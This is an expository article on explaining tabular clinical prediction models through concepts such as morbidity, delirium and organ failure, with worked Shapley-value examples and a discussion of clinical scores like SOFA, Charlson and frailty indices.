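# Explaining models with higher-level concepts that are absent from their data

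## Recorded features, and concepts that no column records

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine-learning research that describes what a trained model does in terms of properties people reason with, such as frailty or kidney failure, rather than the separate inputs the model receives. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers, whose inputs are pixels, but tables raise the same difficulty. A hospital's table may have columns for age, laboratory values and prescriptions, and a model trained on it may predict deaths quite well. A doctor who reads the prediction will often want to know whether it reflects how ill the patient is overall, which no column records.

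### Models, features and explanations

A trained model is a function that takes a list of numbers describing one case and returns an output, which in medicine is often a risk between 0 and 1. Each input is a feature, and in a table a feature is usually one column. To build the model, developers pick a general form with many adjustable numbers, gather training data (past cases with their known outcomes, or labels), and run a procedure that changes the adjustable numbers until the outputs fit the labels.

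Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, did this on a large scale, with the records of about 50 million people in the United States. Their features were codes for diagnoses, procedures, drugs and test results, and the patient's age in each year. For type 2 diabetes, a patient's label was 1 if a first diagnosis came within a three-year window ending in December 2020, and 0 otherwise. This is clinical risk prediction, which Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, distinguish from diagnosis because it estimates the chance of a future illness instead of detecting a present one. The diabetes model reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92, which means that if one patient who was later diagnosed and one who was not are chosen at random, the model gives the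 higher risk to the first about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A good AUC does not show why a particular patient scored high. To explain individual scores, Grout and colleagues used a post-hoc method, in which the analyst leaves the trained model unchanged and studies how its outputs relate to its inputs. Their method was feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its share in a prediction. They calculated these scores using Shapley values, which come from an averaging rule in game theory.

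The column is the obvious unit for explanation methods for tables, and some definitions assume it. Mesinovic and colleagues, for example, define interpreting a decision as understanding it "in terms of the input features". Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, consider this reliance on raw columns a fundamental limitation. They suggest that when a prediction depends on age and zip code, a reader would grasp it more easily through the single concept of socio-economic status. They base their argument on cognitive psychology and earlier user studies rather than a new experiment. Li, in *Detecting Concepts*, adds that a list of feature scores can express only as much as the available features allow.

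### What makes something a concept

A concept is a property people reason with, whether or not a column records it. Researchers have used the word loosely. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) sorts concepts into four types: attributes that humans define, clusters of similar cases that a network forms, representative examples or parts of them, and fragments of text describing a class. Overall illness, which a doctor might ask about, is a human-defined attribute. According to the survey, concepts of this type generally require extra data in which someone has marked where the concept applies.

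The word "concept" can be confusing in work on health records, because health informatics often uses it for any coded entry, as Grout and colleagues do. A drug code is a concept in their sense, but for the purpose of explanation it is a feature. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (2020) illustrates the difference between features and concepts with a patient whose record contains one code for the sedative lorazepam and another for generalised anxiety, while the clinician thinks in terms of the patient's condition.

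*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) treats a model's features and inner values as spanning one space and human concepts as spanning another. It defines an interpretation as a function from the model's space to the human one. The function need not be perfect, and it will never cover every human concept. Users of the paper's method define a concept by supplying examples, so the concept does not have to appear among the features or even in the training data. For a table, the simplest such function is a concept function, g, which takes a patient's recorded features and returns the concept's value. An expert can write g by hand, or a computer can learn it from labels.

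Karolczak and Stefanowski define a concept in tabular data more narrowly, as a coherent combination of particular feature values, such as "financial instability" for an income between $15,000 and $25,000 together with a debt above $5,000. Specifying values is useful because "income and debt" alone does not describe a condition anyone could be in. But they also require that the model use the combination as a single unit in its decisions. Morbidity is a concept even if a given model's output is unrelated to it. A doctor would want to test whether the two are connected, but this definition assumes that they are.

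### A patient with a morbidity of 6

A small example makes the later arithmetic easy to follow. A model takes three features: a patient's age, the number of sick days in the past year and the number of therapies under way. Its output is a risk score. The concept of interest is morbidity, and its index is an invention for the purpose of illustration, with no clinical standing. Write

a = (age − 40)/10, s = sick days/10, t = number of therapies,

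and let morbidity be m = a + s + t. The patient is 70 years old, had 20 sick days and has one therapy. Explanations usually need something to compare a patient with, so there is also a baseline patient, for whom all three terms are zero.

| | Patient | Rescaled | Baseline patient | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | a = 3 | 40 | a = 0 |
| Sick days in the past year | 20 | s = 2 | 0 | s = 0 |
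| Therapies | 1 | t = 1 | 0 | t = 0 |
| Morbidity (not a column) | | m = 6 | | m = 0 |

The formula for m is the concept function g of this example. Counting ten years of age, ten sick days and one therapy equally is a judgement, and another author could weigh them differently. The formula also discards information. A 50-year-old with 30 sick days and two therapies has a = 1, s = 3 and t = 2, so m is again 6, although a doctor would hardly consider the two patients alike.

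### Three ways a concept can be absent

A composite concept is defined by a formula or rule over several features. Morbidity in the example is a composite concept because, although the table has no column for it, anyone with the formula can compute it without error from the three features.

In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) worked with intensive-care records that they had turned into 70,770 features per hour of a patient's stay. They identified acute kidney injury without needing a doctor's verdict on each patient. They applied the KDIGO criteria, an international grading scheme, to the patients' levels of serum creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and obtained a stage from 1 to 3. This method requires that someone measured creatinine, so for the comparison group without kidney injury they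 accepted only admissions with at least one normal measurement.

Delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care, is harder because no formula over ordinary columns defines it. It is a latent concept, meaning a condition that we assume is real but that the features only indicate. Hospitals have a diagnosis code for delirium, so the data may include a column for it, but staff often leave it empty. *Delirium is under-reported in discharge summaries and in hospital administrative systems* (Ibitoye, So and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 studies. Delirium affects about one in four hospitalised older adults, yet in studies of whole hospital or healthcare databases, only 1.5% to 3.4% of patients had the code. Even in smaller studies where researchers checked for delirium themselves, coding rates were at most 49%.

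Recovering such a concept requires labels from outside the table. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning approach to identifying delirium from electronic health records*, took their labels from a standard bedside assessment of 76 intensive-care patients in New York, of whom 17 tested positive at least once. Only 6 of those 17 had a delirium code, and so did 10 of the 59 who never tested positive. (Some of those 10 may have been delirious on a day without an assessment, since patients were assessed 1.6 times on average.) The team then learned a concept function from these labels by training a model to infer the bedside result from age, sex, other illnesses, drugs and diagnoses.

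The function first reached an AUC of 0.874, but that figure came from only 76 patients and was unreliable. The AUC fell to 0.625 when the team applied the same design to a second set of intensive-care records, from 3,603 patients, even though they recalculated all the weights on the new data. The function gave the most weight to muscle-relaxing drugs, then to a diagnosis of respiratory failure, and the team suggests that both may stand in for mechanical ventilation. The columns indicate delirium largely through records of the treatment that tends to go with it, and those records can differ between hospitals. Larger datasets still need outside labels. *Daily Automated Prediction of Delirium Risk in Hospitalized Patients* used 23,006 patients and many more features, and it too relied on bedside screens to determine who had delirium.

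In some cases the columns hold no information about the concept. Fluoropyrimidines are a family of chemotherapy drugs that the body breaks down with an enzyme called DPD. *Survey-based perspectives and reported barriers to DPYD testing among U.S. oncologists* reports that up to 7% of patients carry a variant of the DPYD gene that leaves them partly deficient in the enzyme, which exposes them to severe side effects. If the three-column table from the example is filled in before anyone has received the drug, there is no evident reason why a partial deficiency should add sick days or therapies, and an inherited variant does not change with age. If so, the share of carriers is the same for every combination of age, sick days and therapies, and the best estimate of any patient's chance of being a carrier is that overall share. No method of explanation can improve on this estimate using the table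 alone. The model's output depends only on the same three columns, so its average is also the same for carriers as for everyone else.

The remedy is to add a new column. *Identification of a large DPYD gene deletion undetected by standard genotyping* reports that the European Medicines Agency recommends testing before treatment, by either measuring uracil in the blood or looking for four known DPYD variants. The paper describes a patient with severe side effects whose gene deletion the standard genetic test had missed, so a column of these test results would itself be only an indication.

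Whether a concept is recoverable therefore depends on the table as much as on the concept. If someone had filled in the three columns a month after chemotherapy began, the carriers' side effects might well have shown up as sick days, leaving a faint trace of the deficiency. A faint trace can also be hard to tell from none. Mincu and colleagues tested whether the inner values of their kidney model, which did not have sex as a feature, distinguished women from men, and found no significant difference. They declined to conclude that the model made no use of sex. The groups of patients may have been too mixed, or they may have examined the wrong hours.

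### Two questions to ask of a model

Suppose the concept is recoverable and the patient's morbidity is 6. That is a fact about the patient and would be true even if the model had never existed, so it doesn't establish that the model's output depends on morbidity. Mincu and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a concept can be present in a patient's data without the model relying on it for its prediction.

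If the output does depend on morbidity, it may depend on morbidity as such or only on some of its ingredients, a distinction that is easier to overlook. For example, one model might return a + s + t, which is morbidity itself, and another might return 2a, which is age alone on a different scale. Both return 6 for the 70-year-old and 0 for the baseline patient. In any population where older people are also sicker, both will tend to give higher scores to patients with higher morbidity, so someone who looked only at that tendency could report that each model "uses morbidity".

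For the 50-year-old with 30 sick days and two therapies, the first model returns 6 again, but the second returns 2. In general, a model's output depends on morbidity as such when it can be written as h(m) for some non-constant function h, so that any two patients with the same morbidity get the same output. The age-only model fails this condition, so telling a doctor that a patient's risk is low because morbidity is low would be wrong for a fairly young patient with many sick days and several therapies.

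For a latent concept such as delirium, the same question applies to its indications rather than its ingredients. A model that predicts long hospital stays might respond strongly to muscle-relaxing drugs. Those drugs also carried the most weight in the delirium function that Kim, Hua and colleagues trained, so the model's output would rise and fall with estimated delirium. This could happen even if the model were sensitive only to ventilation.

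## Why scores for single features cannot settle questions about a concept

To find out whether a model depends on a concept or only on some of its ingredients, an analyst would normally start with feature attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of dividing a prediction among the features relies on assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the patient with. These assumptions matter in practice. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both rank the features identically.

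### How a Shapley value divides a prediction

Shapley values were devised to divide a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the profit they add on arrival, averaged over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. When the method is applied to a model, the input features replace the employees and the output replaces the profit.

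A column cannot simply stay at home, since the model needs a number for every input. The simplest solution is to give an absent column the baseline patient's value, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley. Let v(S) be the model's output when the columns in the set S have the patient's values and all other columns have the baseline patient's. With n columns, the Shapley value of column i is

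φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of columns in S. The second bracket is the change in output when column i joins S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the columns of S come before i.

The scores always add up to the model's output for the patient minus its output for the baseline patient. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the widely used SHAP method on this basis in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and meet two mild conditions: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when its contribution grows.

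### Two models with the same scores

The 70-year-old patient from the earlier example has a = 3, s = 2 and t = 1, which gives a morbidity of m = 6. Model A outputs 12 if m ≥ 6 and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 4 to its output for each of the conditions a ≥ 3, s ≥ 2 and t ≥ 1 that holds, without ever summing a, s and t. Both models output 12 for this patient and 0 for the baseline patient.

In model A, the output stays at 0 until all three columns are present, because even the two largest terms sum to only 3 + 2 = 5. The last column added raises the output by the full 12. Each column is last in two of the six possible orders, so its average contribution is 12 × 2/6 = 4. In model B, each column contributes 4 in every order, so the Shapley values are (4, 4, 4) for both models.

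Only model A uses morbidity itself. An 80-year-old with 20 sick days and no therapies has a = 4, s = 2 and t = 0, so m is again 6. Model A outputs 12, as it does for everyone with that morbidity, but model B outputs 8. A doctor who had only the first patient's scores could not have known whether to expect 12 or 8. In model A, the 12 is a joint effect of the three columns, and the Shapley value divides a joint effect equally among the columns involved, as Enouen and Liu explain in *InstaSHAP* (2025). Each column's third then looks just like an effect that the column has alone.

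### Scores for interactions between features

The best reply is to score the joint effects separately. For two columns i and j, the interaction is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), which is what the pair adds beyond the separate contributions of its members. For all three columns, the corresponding quantity is

v({a, s, t}) − v({a, s}) − v({a, t}) − v({s, t}) + v({a}) + v({s}) + v({t}) − v(∅).

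Model A gives 12 here, since every term but the first is zero. Model B gives 12 − 24 + 12 − 0 = 0.

In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) turn such differences into a full set of scores that still add up to the change in output. The analyst chooses the maximum size of the groups of columns to report. With groups of up to three, model A gets a score of 12 for the triple and zero for everything else, while model B gets 4 for each column and no interactions. This is an improvement because a doctor can see from the scores that model A responds to the combination.

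Scoring groups of features also has drawbacks. If the analyst stops at pairs, each pair in model A gets 4 of the output of 12, and the reader can no longer see that all three columns were necessary. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, doesn't preserve the total. For model A it gives 4 to each column, 6 to each pair and 12 to the triple, which adds up to 42 for an output of 12. The number of groups is also a problem. The intensive-care records that Mincu and colleagues used have 70,770 features per hour, which form about 59 trillion triples.

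Even the full set of interaction scores cannot identify morbidity. Let model C output 12 when all three of model B's conditions hold, and 0 otherwise. For the 70-year-old, model C outputs 12 with all columns present and 0 when any column takes its baseline value. Model A does the same, so v(S) is identical in the two models for all eight sets of columns. Any score an analyst calculates from those eight numbers is therefore identical too.

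| Model | Output for the 70-year-old | Score of each column | Three-way interaction | Output for the 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 if m ≥ 6 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| B: 4 for each condition | 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| C: 12 if all conditions hold | 12 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

A different baseline can distinguish model A from model C. Compared with a 40-year-old who had 30 sick days and no therapies, the 70-year-old has Shapley values for age, sick days and therapies of (10, −2, 4) in model A and (6, 0, 6) in model C. But an analyst cannot tell from the values 10, −2 and 4 that model A depends on morbidity. That requires already having the formula for m and comparing patients who share its value.

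### Giving morbidity a column of its own

Adding morbidity to the table as another column does not solve the problem, because its Baseline Shapley score is always zero. The model never receives the new column, so changing it does not change the output. Sundararajan and Najmi consider it desirable for such columns to score zero, and call this rule the dummy axiom. Under this rule, morbidity scores zero even in model A, whose output depends only on morbidity.

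Another version of the Shapley value, the conditional version, can give a non-zero score to a column that the model never receives. It defines v(S) as the model's average output over patients who match the present patient on the columns in S. Morbidity would then get a non-zero score in model A, since the output is always 12 when m = 6. It would generally get one in model B too, and in a model that uses only age, provided that older patients also tend to have higher morbidity. Sundararajan and Najmi found this effect in data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model ignored seven of the ten columns, yet the conditional version gave all seven non-zero scores. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index (BMI). Conditional Shapley values still ranked BMI as important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did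 use.

The other fix is to retrain the model with morbidity as a fourth column. But this produces a new model, which may rely on morbidity even if the old one did not. Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that train a separate model for each subset of features. They argue that in practice the new models are not closely enough related to the original to explain it.

Retraining doesn't give a clear answer about the new model either. Since m is exactly a + s + t, training could produce a model that checks whether the new column is at least 6, or one that adds up the three old columns and ignores the new one. The two would agree on every real patient. For the 70-year-old, morbidity would score 12 and the other columns zero under the first model, while the old columns would each score 4 and morbidity zero under the second.

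### Correlated columns

Suppose a table records both sick days and days of sick pay, which are always equal, and the model uses only sick days. Baseline Shapley gives all the credit to sick days, but conditional Shapley splits it between the two columns, because once either is known the other adds nothing. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) derives this result for two fully correlated features, showing that the second halves the first one's Shapley value. Few clinical columns duplicate each other exactly, but many overlap, and with weaker correlations the change in credit is harder to predict. According to *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026), conditioning on one feature changes the distribution of the others, which alters how the method assigns their contributions.

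Ignoring the correlation also has a drawback. The usual practical method, marginal Shapley values, fills in absent columns with values from other patients, regardless of what the present columns contain. It can therefore create an impossible patient, with 20 sick days and no sick pay. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, reject explanations based on such invented cases because they describe the model outside the population for which it was trained. Chen and colleagues defend both conditional and marginal values because they answer different questions. Conditional values show what information the output reflects, and marginal values show what the model computes. Whether a model uses morbidity as such is a question about what it computes, so marginal values are more relevant here, even though they can involve invented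 patients.

Correlation also affects which model training produces. If two columns carry nearly the same information, small chance differences in training can determine which one the model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that for such columns no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Some equally good models rely more on the first column and others more on the second. A faithful ranking has to match each model, so it changes on retraining. A stable ranking that puts one column first is wrong about some of the models, and one that declares a tie is incomplete.

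They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models and accepting ties between interchangeable columns. This is sensible for someone who wants to know which columns matter for predicting an outcome, but less helpful to a hospital that uses one particular model, since the average may not describe that model.

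All this makes a long list of laboratory values hard to use. When the kidneys fail, creatinine, urea and potassium tend to rise together, and a hospital may measure each of them many times. Shapley values divide a fixed total among all these entries. In a table with 70,770 features, the average score is about 0.000014 even when the predicted risk exceeds the baseline by 1, the largest possible amount. A doctor could look only at the twenty highest scores, but their order may depend on how the method treats correlation or on chance differences in training. And if all twenty belonged to kidney tests, the doctor still wouldn't know whether the model responds to kidney failure or to several test results separately. Adding up the scores of related columns shortens the list but doesn't answer that question, because the total is 12 in models A, B and C.

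### When an attribution rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, state the problem in general terms, starting with the set of models a user considers possible. The prediction for one patient rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of patients, it has a positive chance of excluding some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone left open. For a user who knew only that the model was A, B or C, the scores (4, 4, 4) would exclude nothing.

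They then consider decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about single columns. If the trees can be arbitrarily deep, marginal Shapley values are uninformative, because the scores for one patient depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with that patient. When columns are continuous, a randomly chosen patient almost never shares a value. A deep enough tree can therefore produce any outputs on a finite sample and still have the required scores. Computing scores for more patients doesn't help, as long as their number is finite.

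The scores do become informative if the user knows that the tree has at most K levels of questions, but the guarantee may be weak. The proof uses a sample about as large as the maximum number of end points in the tree, 2^K, which is roughly a thousand patients for K = 10 and a billion for K = 30.

These results assume exact Shapley values and a continuous distribution that covers the whole range of possible inputs. Sick days and therapies are whole numbers, so patients often share values, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the three-column table. The theorem also concerns what a user can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open how much a user could learn from many explanations by accepting merely probable conclusions.

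*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), an earlier paper by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, examines the conclusions that people commonly draw from feature scores. It considers methods whose scores add up to the change in output and treat separate additive effects separately, as SHAP does. It assumes continuous inputs and a flexible class of models, such as neural networks. Under these conditions, a user who sees only the scores has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing about whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases, or whether it responds to the feature at all. Such a guarantee would have to hold for every model in the class, which is a strict standard, but the paper also reports failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

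In one of their examples, a team studying clinical trials had inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. A small change to model A shows why such an inference can fail. Suppose the model outputs 12 when m ≥ 5 instead of m ≥ 6. For the 70-year-old, age and sick days now reach the threshold together, and no other pair does, so the Shapley values are (6, 6, 0). Therapies score zero, although the model counts them as before. If the patient had had only 10 sick days, stopping the one therapy would have lowered the output from 12 to 0.

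Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on inputs chosen to answer it. The example of the 80-year-old is such a test, because comparing two patients with the same morbidity was enough to show that models B and C do not depend on morbidity as such.

### An experiment with known rules

With real patients, nobody knows the true rule behind an illness, so it is hard to check whether an explanation has found it. In *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by writing the rules themselves. They simulated 100,000 people from birth to their 16th birthday, using patterns from a Danish cohort. Each person had three fixed features, such as the mother's age at birth, and yearly counts of three kinds of childhood adversity, labelled Loss,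 SES (socio-economic status) and Dynamic.

Twelve rules determined who became ill. Each rule defined a composite concept that had no column in the data. For example, one rule required a Loss event and an SES event in the same year, and another required the first Dynamic event to come before the first Loss event. The team trained six types of model on each outcome, with some wrong labels added as noise, and calculated SHAP values for the models' predictions.

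Under the rule most like morbidity, a person became ill if a weighted sum of Loss events exceeded 1. Events in the first two years had a weight of 1, and later events had weights falling to 0.1. The explanations did well here. Plots for the whole population showed Loss as the only influential feature, with larger scores at younger ages. A reader could reasonably guess that early losses do more harm. The threshold would be harder to infer, because a model that added a separate effect for each year might produce similar plots.

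Rules about order were harder. For the rule that a Dynamic event must precede a Loss event, the population plots showed that both kinds of event mattered, but not that their order mattered. The scores for two individuals were more revealing. The person who became ill had high scores for both events, while the other had a positive score for a Loss event and negative scores for the absence of an earlier Dynamic event.

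The explanations failed when the team added the condition that SES events prevent the illness. One neural network, InceptionTime, had an AUC that rounded to 100%, but for a person who met the rule, its explanation gave every Dynamic event a negative score. Those scores imply that Dynamic events lowered the risk, although the rule required a Dynamic event. None of the models' explanations correctly showed the role of Dynamic events.

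The study has limits as a test of explanations. Coupland and colleagues already knew the rules when they judged the match by inspecting plots, and they did not count how often a reader could recover a rule. SHAP values also describe the model rather than the rule, so a mismatch might mean that the model had learned something else. That is less plausible for a model that was almost perfect on 20,000 test cases, but SHAP also runs the model on artificial mixtures of life histories, and good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves there. The team suggests interaction scores as a promising next step. These might reveal that two events matter jointly, although models A and C show that different rules can still have the same interactions.

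### What the scores do establish

Some conclusions from feature attributions are sound. Under Baseline Shapley, an unused column always scores zero, so any non-zero score proves that the model uses the column. For example, a non-zero score for a hospital's internal reference number would reveal a fault that might go unnoticed if the model predicts well. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for this kind of debugging because they can show whether a model uses BMI or weight. Günther and colleagues also consider attributions useful for debugging and for exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little damage.

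The same reasoning can refute a claim about a concept. If a model depended on morbidity alone, every column other than age, sick days and therapies would score zero, so a non-zero score for postcode would rule that claim out.

Attributions can confirm that a model uses a concept if the analyst knows enough about the model's form. In a linear model, each score under Baseline Shapley is the column's coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the baseline value. Suppose the scores for the 70-year-old are (3, 2, 1). Dividing them by a = 3, s = 2 and t = 1 gives a coefficient of 1 for each column, so the model must be a + s + t plus a constant, which is morbidity on a shifted scale. This also works for logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, if the analyst scores the linear sum before the model converts it into a probability.

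## Defining a concept that was never recorded

An analyst who finds a coefficient of 1 for each of a, s and t can recognise morbidity only because someone has already defined it as m = a + s + t. Other methods also require the user to supply the concept in a form that a computer can apply to a patient, whether they work from a model's inputs and outputs, as CLEF does, or from the internals of a neural network. *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists three sources of such definitions: associations that people draw up by hand, existing ontologies (formal catalogues of terms) and labelled examples. In medicine there is often a published formula as well.

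### Published clinical scores

Intensive-care staff use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to describe how badly a patient's organs are working. *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a consensus meeting in 1994. Each of six organ systems gets 0 to 4 points, based on its worst value in a 24-hour period, so the total runs from 0 to 24. Here is the calculation for an invented patient.

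| Organ system | Measurement | Patient's value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in the blood divided by the fraction of oxygen breathed in (mmHg) | 250 | 2 (below 300) |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 is fully alert | 14 | 1 (13 to 14) |
| Circulation | Blood pressure, and drugs that raise it | 75 mmHg on norepinephrine at 0.05 µg/kg/min | 3 (any dose up to 0.1) |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dl) | 1.5 | 1 (1.2 to 1.9) |
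| Clotting | Platelets (billions per litre) | 90 | 2 (below 100) |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dl) | 2.5 | 2 (2.0 to 3.4) |
| Total | | | 11 |

To use SOFA as a concept function, an analyst needs all these measurements and a rule for each gap in them, and the total is sensitive to those rules. *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* used a simplified version that ignores drugs that raise blood pressure. Our patient's pressure of 75 then earns no points and the total drops to 8, although the pressure may be normal only because of the drug. Sedation also prevents a proper assessment of alertness. Lambden and colleagues propose carrying forward the last coma score from before the patient was put on a ventilator, or recording a normal 15 if there is none. A missing entry could therefore reduce our patient's total from 11 to 10.

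A score's name may not identify its formula. *Current Utility of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score* lists one variant called mSOFA, which omits the brain component, and another called MSOFA, which omits platelets.

The Charlson comorbidity index measures the burden of long-term illness. According to *An electronic application for rapidly calculating Charlson comorbidity score*, its developers derived it in 1987 from data on deaths within a year among patients at one New York hospital. They converted each disease's relative risk of death into a weight. For example, a relative risk of at least 1.5 but below 2.5 gave a weight of 2. In the version that *Relationship between Dysphagia and Home Discharge among Older Patients Receiving Hospital Rehabilitation* uses, diabetes and chronic lung disease add 1 point each, moderate or severe kidney disease adds 2, and metastatic cancer or AIDS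 adds 6. Patients in their seventies get 3 more points for age. A 74-year-old with diabetes, chronic lung disease and moderate kidney disease scores 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7.

Any explanation that uses these weights relies on death rates from 1987. The weight of 6 for AIDS was set before effective treatment for HIV existed. *Developing an adapted Charlson comorbidity index for ischemic stroke outcome studies* cites work suggesting that the weights may need revision as treatments and outcomes change.

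Refitting the weights to new data can make some of them negative. *New Morbidity and Comorbidity Scores based on the Structure of the ICD-10* describes a similar index with fitted weights from −7 to 12, and explains that the negative weights are a statistical artefact and do not mean that a disease protects anyone. Such an index may predict deaths well, but it is a poor definition of how ill someone is, because an extra disease can lower the score.

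An analyst also has to decide which entries in the table count as evidence of a disease. *Relative effectiveness of high-dose versus standard-dose influenza vaccine against hospitalizations and mortality* used a version of the Charlson index in which a single prescription for a diabetes drug counts as diabetes. This rule includes diabetic patients who have no diagnosis code, but it can also include patients without diabetes, because some drugs in that category are used to treat heart failure.

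A frailty index is simpler because every item has the same weight. *Association of Frailty With Transfusions, Hospitalizations, and Survival* (Hamparsumian, La and colleagues, 2026) applied one to 2,285 US veterans starting treatment for myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of blood disorders. The score is the proportion of 31 deficits that appear in three years of a patient's records. The deficits are 14 illnesses, 8 problems of function such as falls, and 9 others covering cognition and mood, the senses, and general symptoms such as weight loss. Patients who score below 0.2 are classed as non-frail, those from 0.2 to just under 0.3 as mildly frail, and those at 0.3 or above as moderately to severely frail. Six deficits give a score of 0.19 and seven give 0.23, so one extra code in the records can move a patient into another category.

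### What it means for a definition to be valid

The SOFA total is a composite concept. A patient with the values in the table has a score of 11 by definition, and no other fact about the patient could make that score wrong. Organ failure is a latent concept, because the six measurements are only evidence of it. For example, creatinine comes from muscle, so someone with very little muscle can have failing kidneys and a normal creatinine level.

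The same formula can therefore serve either kind of concept, depending on the claim. "This model depends on the SOFA score" is about a formula, so for it to be valid the analyst only has to calculate the score correctly and state the version. "This model depends on how badly the organs are failing" also requires evidence that the score tracks the severity of organ failure.

Researchers look for several kinds of evidence that a score measures the intended condition. Content validity means that the score's components cover the condition. Construct validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same condition and is distinguishable from measures of different ones. Predictive validity means that higher scores precede the outcomes that the condition should cause.

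The developers of SOFA-2, a 2025 revision of the SOFA score, had planned to add the gut and the immune system. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) explains that they left out the gut for insufficient predictive validity and the immune system for insufficient content validity. Intensive-care doctors often assess both, so their idea of organ failure is still broader than the formula.

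The frailty index has all three kinds of support, including agreement with geriatricians' own assessments. Hamparsumian and colleagues stress that frailty is distinct from comorbidity, the accumulation of illnesses, but the formula does not fully separate the two. A veteran with ten of the 14 illnesses and no other deficit, such as trouble walking, seeing or remembering, scores 10/31 = 0.32 and counts as moderately to severely frail.

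Predictive validity is the weakest support for a concept's definition when the model being explained predicts the same outcome. The Charlson index's weights come from death rates, so a good mortality model will tend to give higher risks to patients with higher Charlson scores, whether or not it computes anything like the index.

### Changing the weights

Suppose a doctor considers one therapy a stronger sign of illness than ten years of age and so counts each therapy twice, which gives m₂ = a + s + 2t. Model A from the earlier comparison outputs 12 if a + s + t ≥ 6 and 0 otherwise. The following table keeps the same model and patients.

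| Patient | a + s + t | a + s + 2t | Output of model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, 20 sick days, 1 therapy | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Aged 80, 20 sick days, no therapies | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Aged 50, 30 sick days, 2 therapies | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Aged 70, no sick days, 2 therapies | 5 | 7 | 0 |

With the original weights, the first three patients are equally ill and get the same output, as they must if the model depends on morbidity as such. With the new weights, the first and last patients both have a morbidity of 7, but the model outputs 12 for one and 0 for the other, so under this definition it does not depend on morbidity as such. Both explanations are true of the same model because "morbidity" refers to a different quantity in each.

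The switch from SOFA to SOFA-2 had a similar effect on real patients. In *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, Ono, Uchino and colleagues (2026) calculated both scores for 134,528 intensive-care admissions in Japan. The averages were close, at 5.64 and 5.81, but many patients' scores changed. The team then formed three groups of 15,898 patients with identical distributions of SOFA-2. In the group whose old score was at least two points higher than the new one, 9.0% died in intensive care, compared with 5.0% in the group whose old score was at least two points lower. When the team matched patients on the old score instead, those with higher new scores died more often. Patients with the same score under one formula can therefore differ in ways that the other formula detects.

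An analyst could misuse this freedom. The model that returns 2a uses only age, but it depends perfectly on "morbidity" if morbidity has weights of 2, 0 and 0. To guard against this, the analyst can choose the definition before looking at the model, then check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable weights. The influenza trial similarly repeated its analysis with several versions of the Charlson index.

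### Rules over ranges of values

Instead of a formula, an expert can give a range for each of a few columns. In the running example, the rule might be an age of at least 70, at least 20 sick days and at least one therapy. Model C from the earlier comparison outputs 12 under this same condition. Such a rule is easy to read, but it excludes anyone who narrowly misses one range. A 69-year-old with 30 sick days and five therapies falls outside it, despite having m = 2.9 + 3 + 5 = 10.9. In a sum, a high value in one column can also make up for a low value in another, which no single set of ranges can express.

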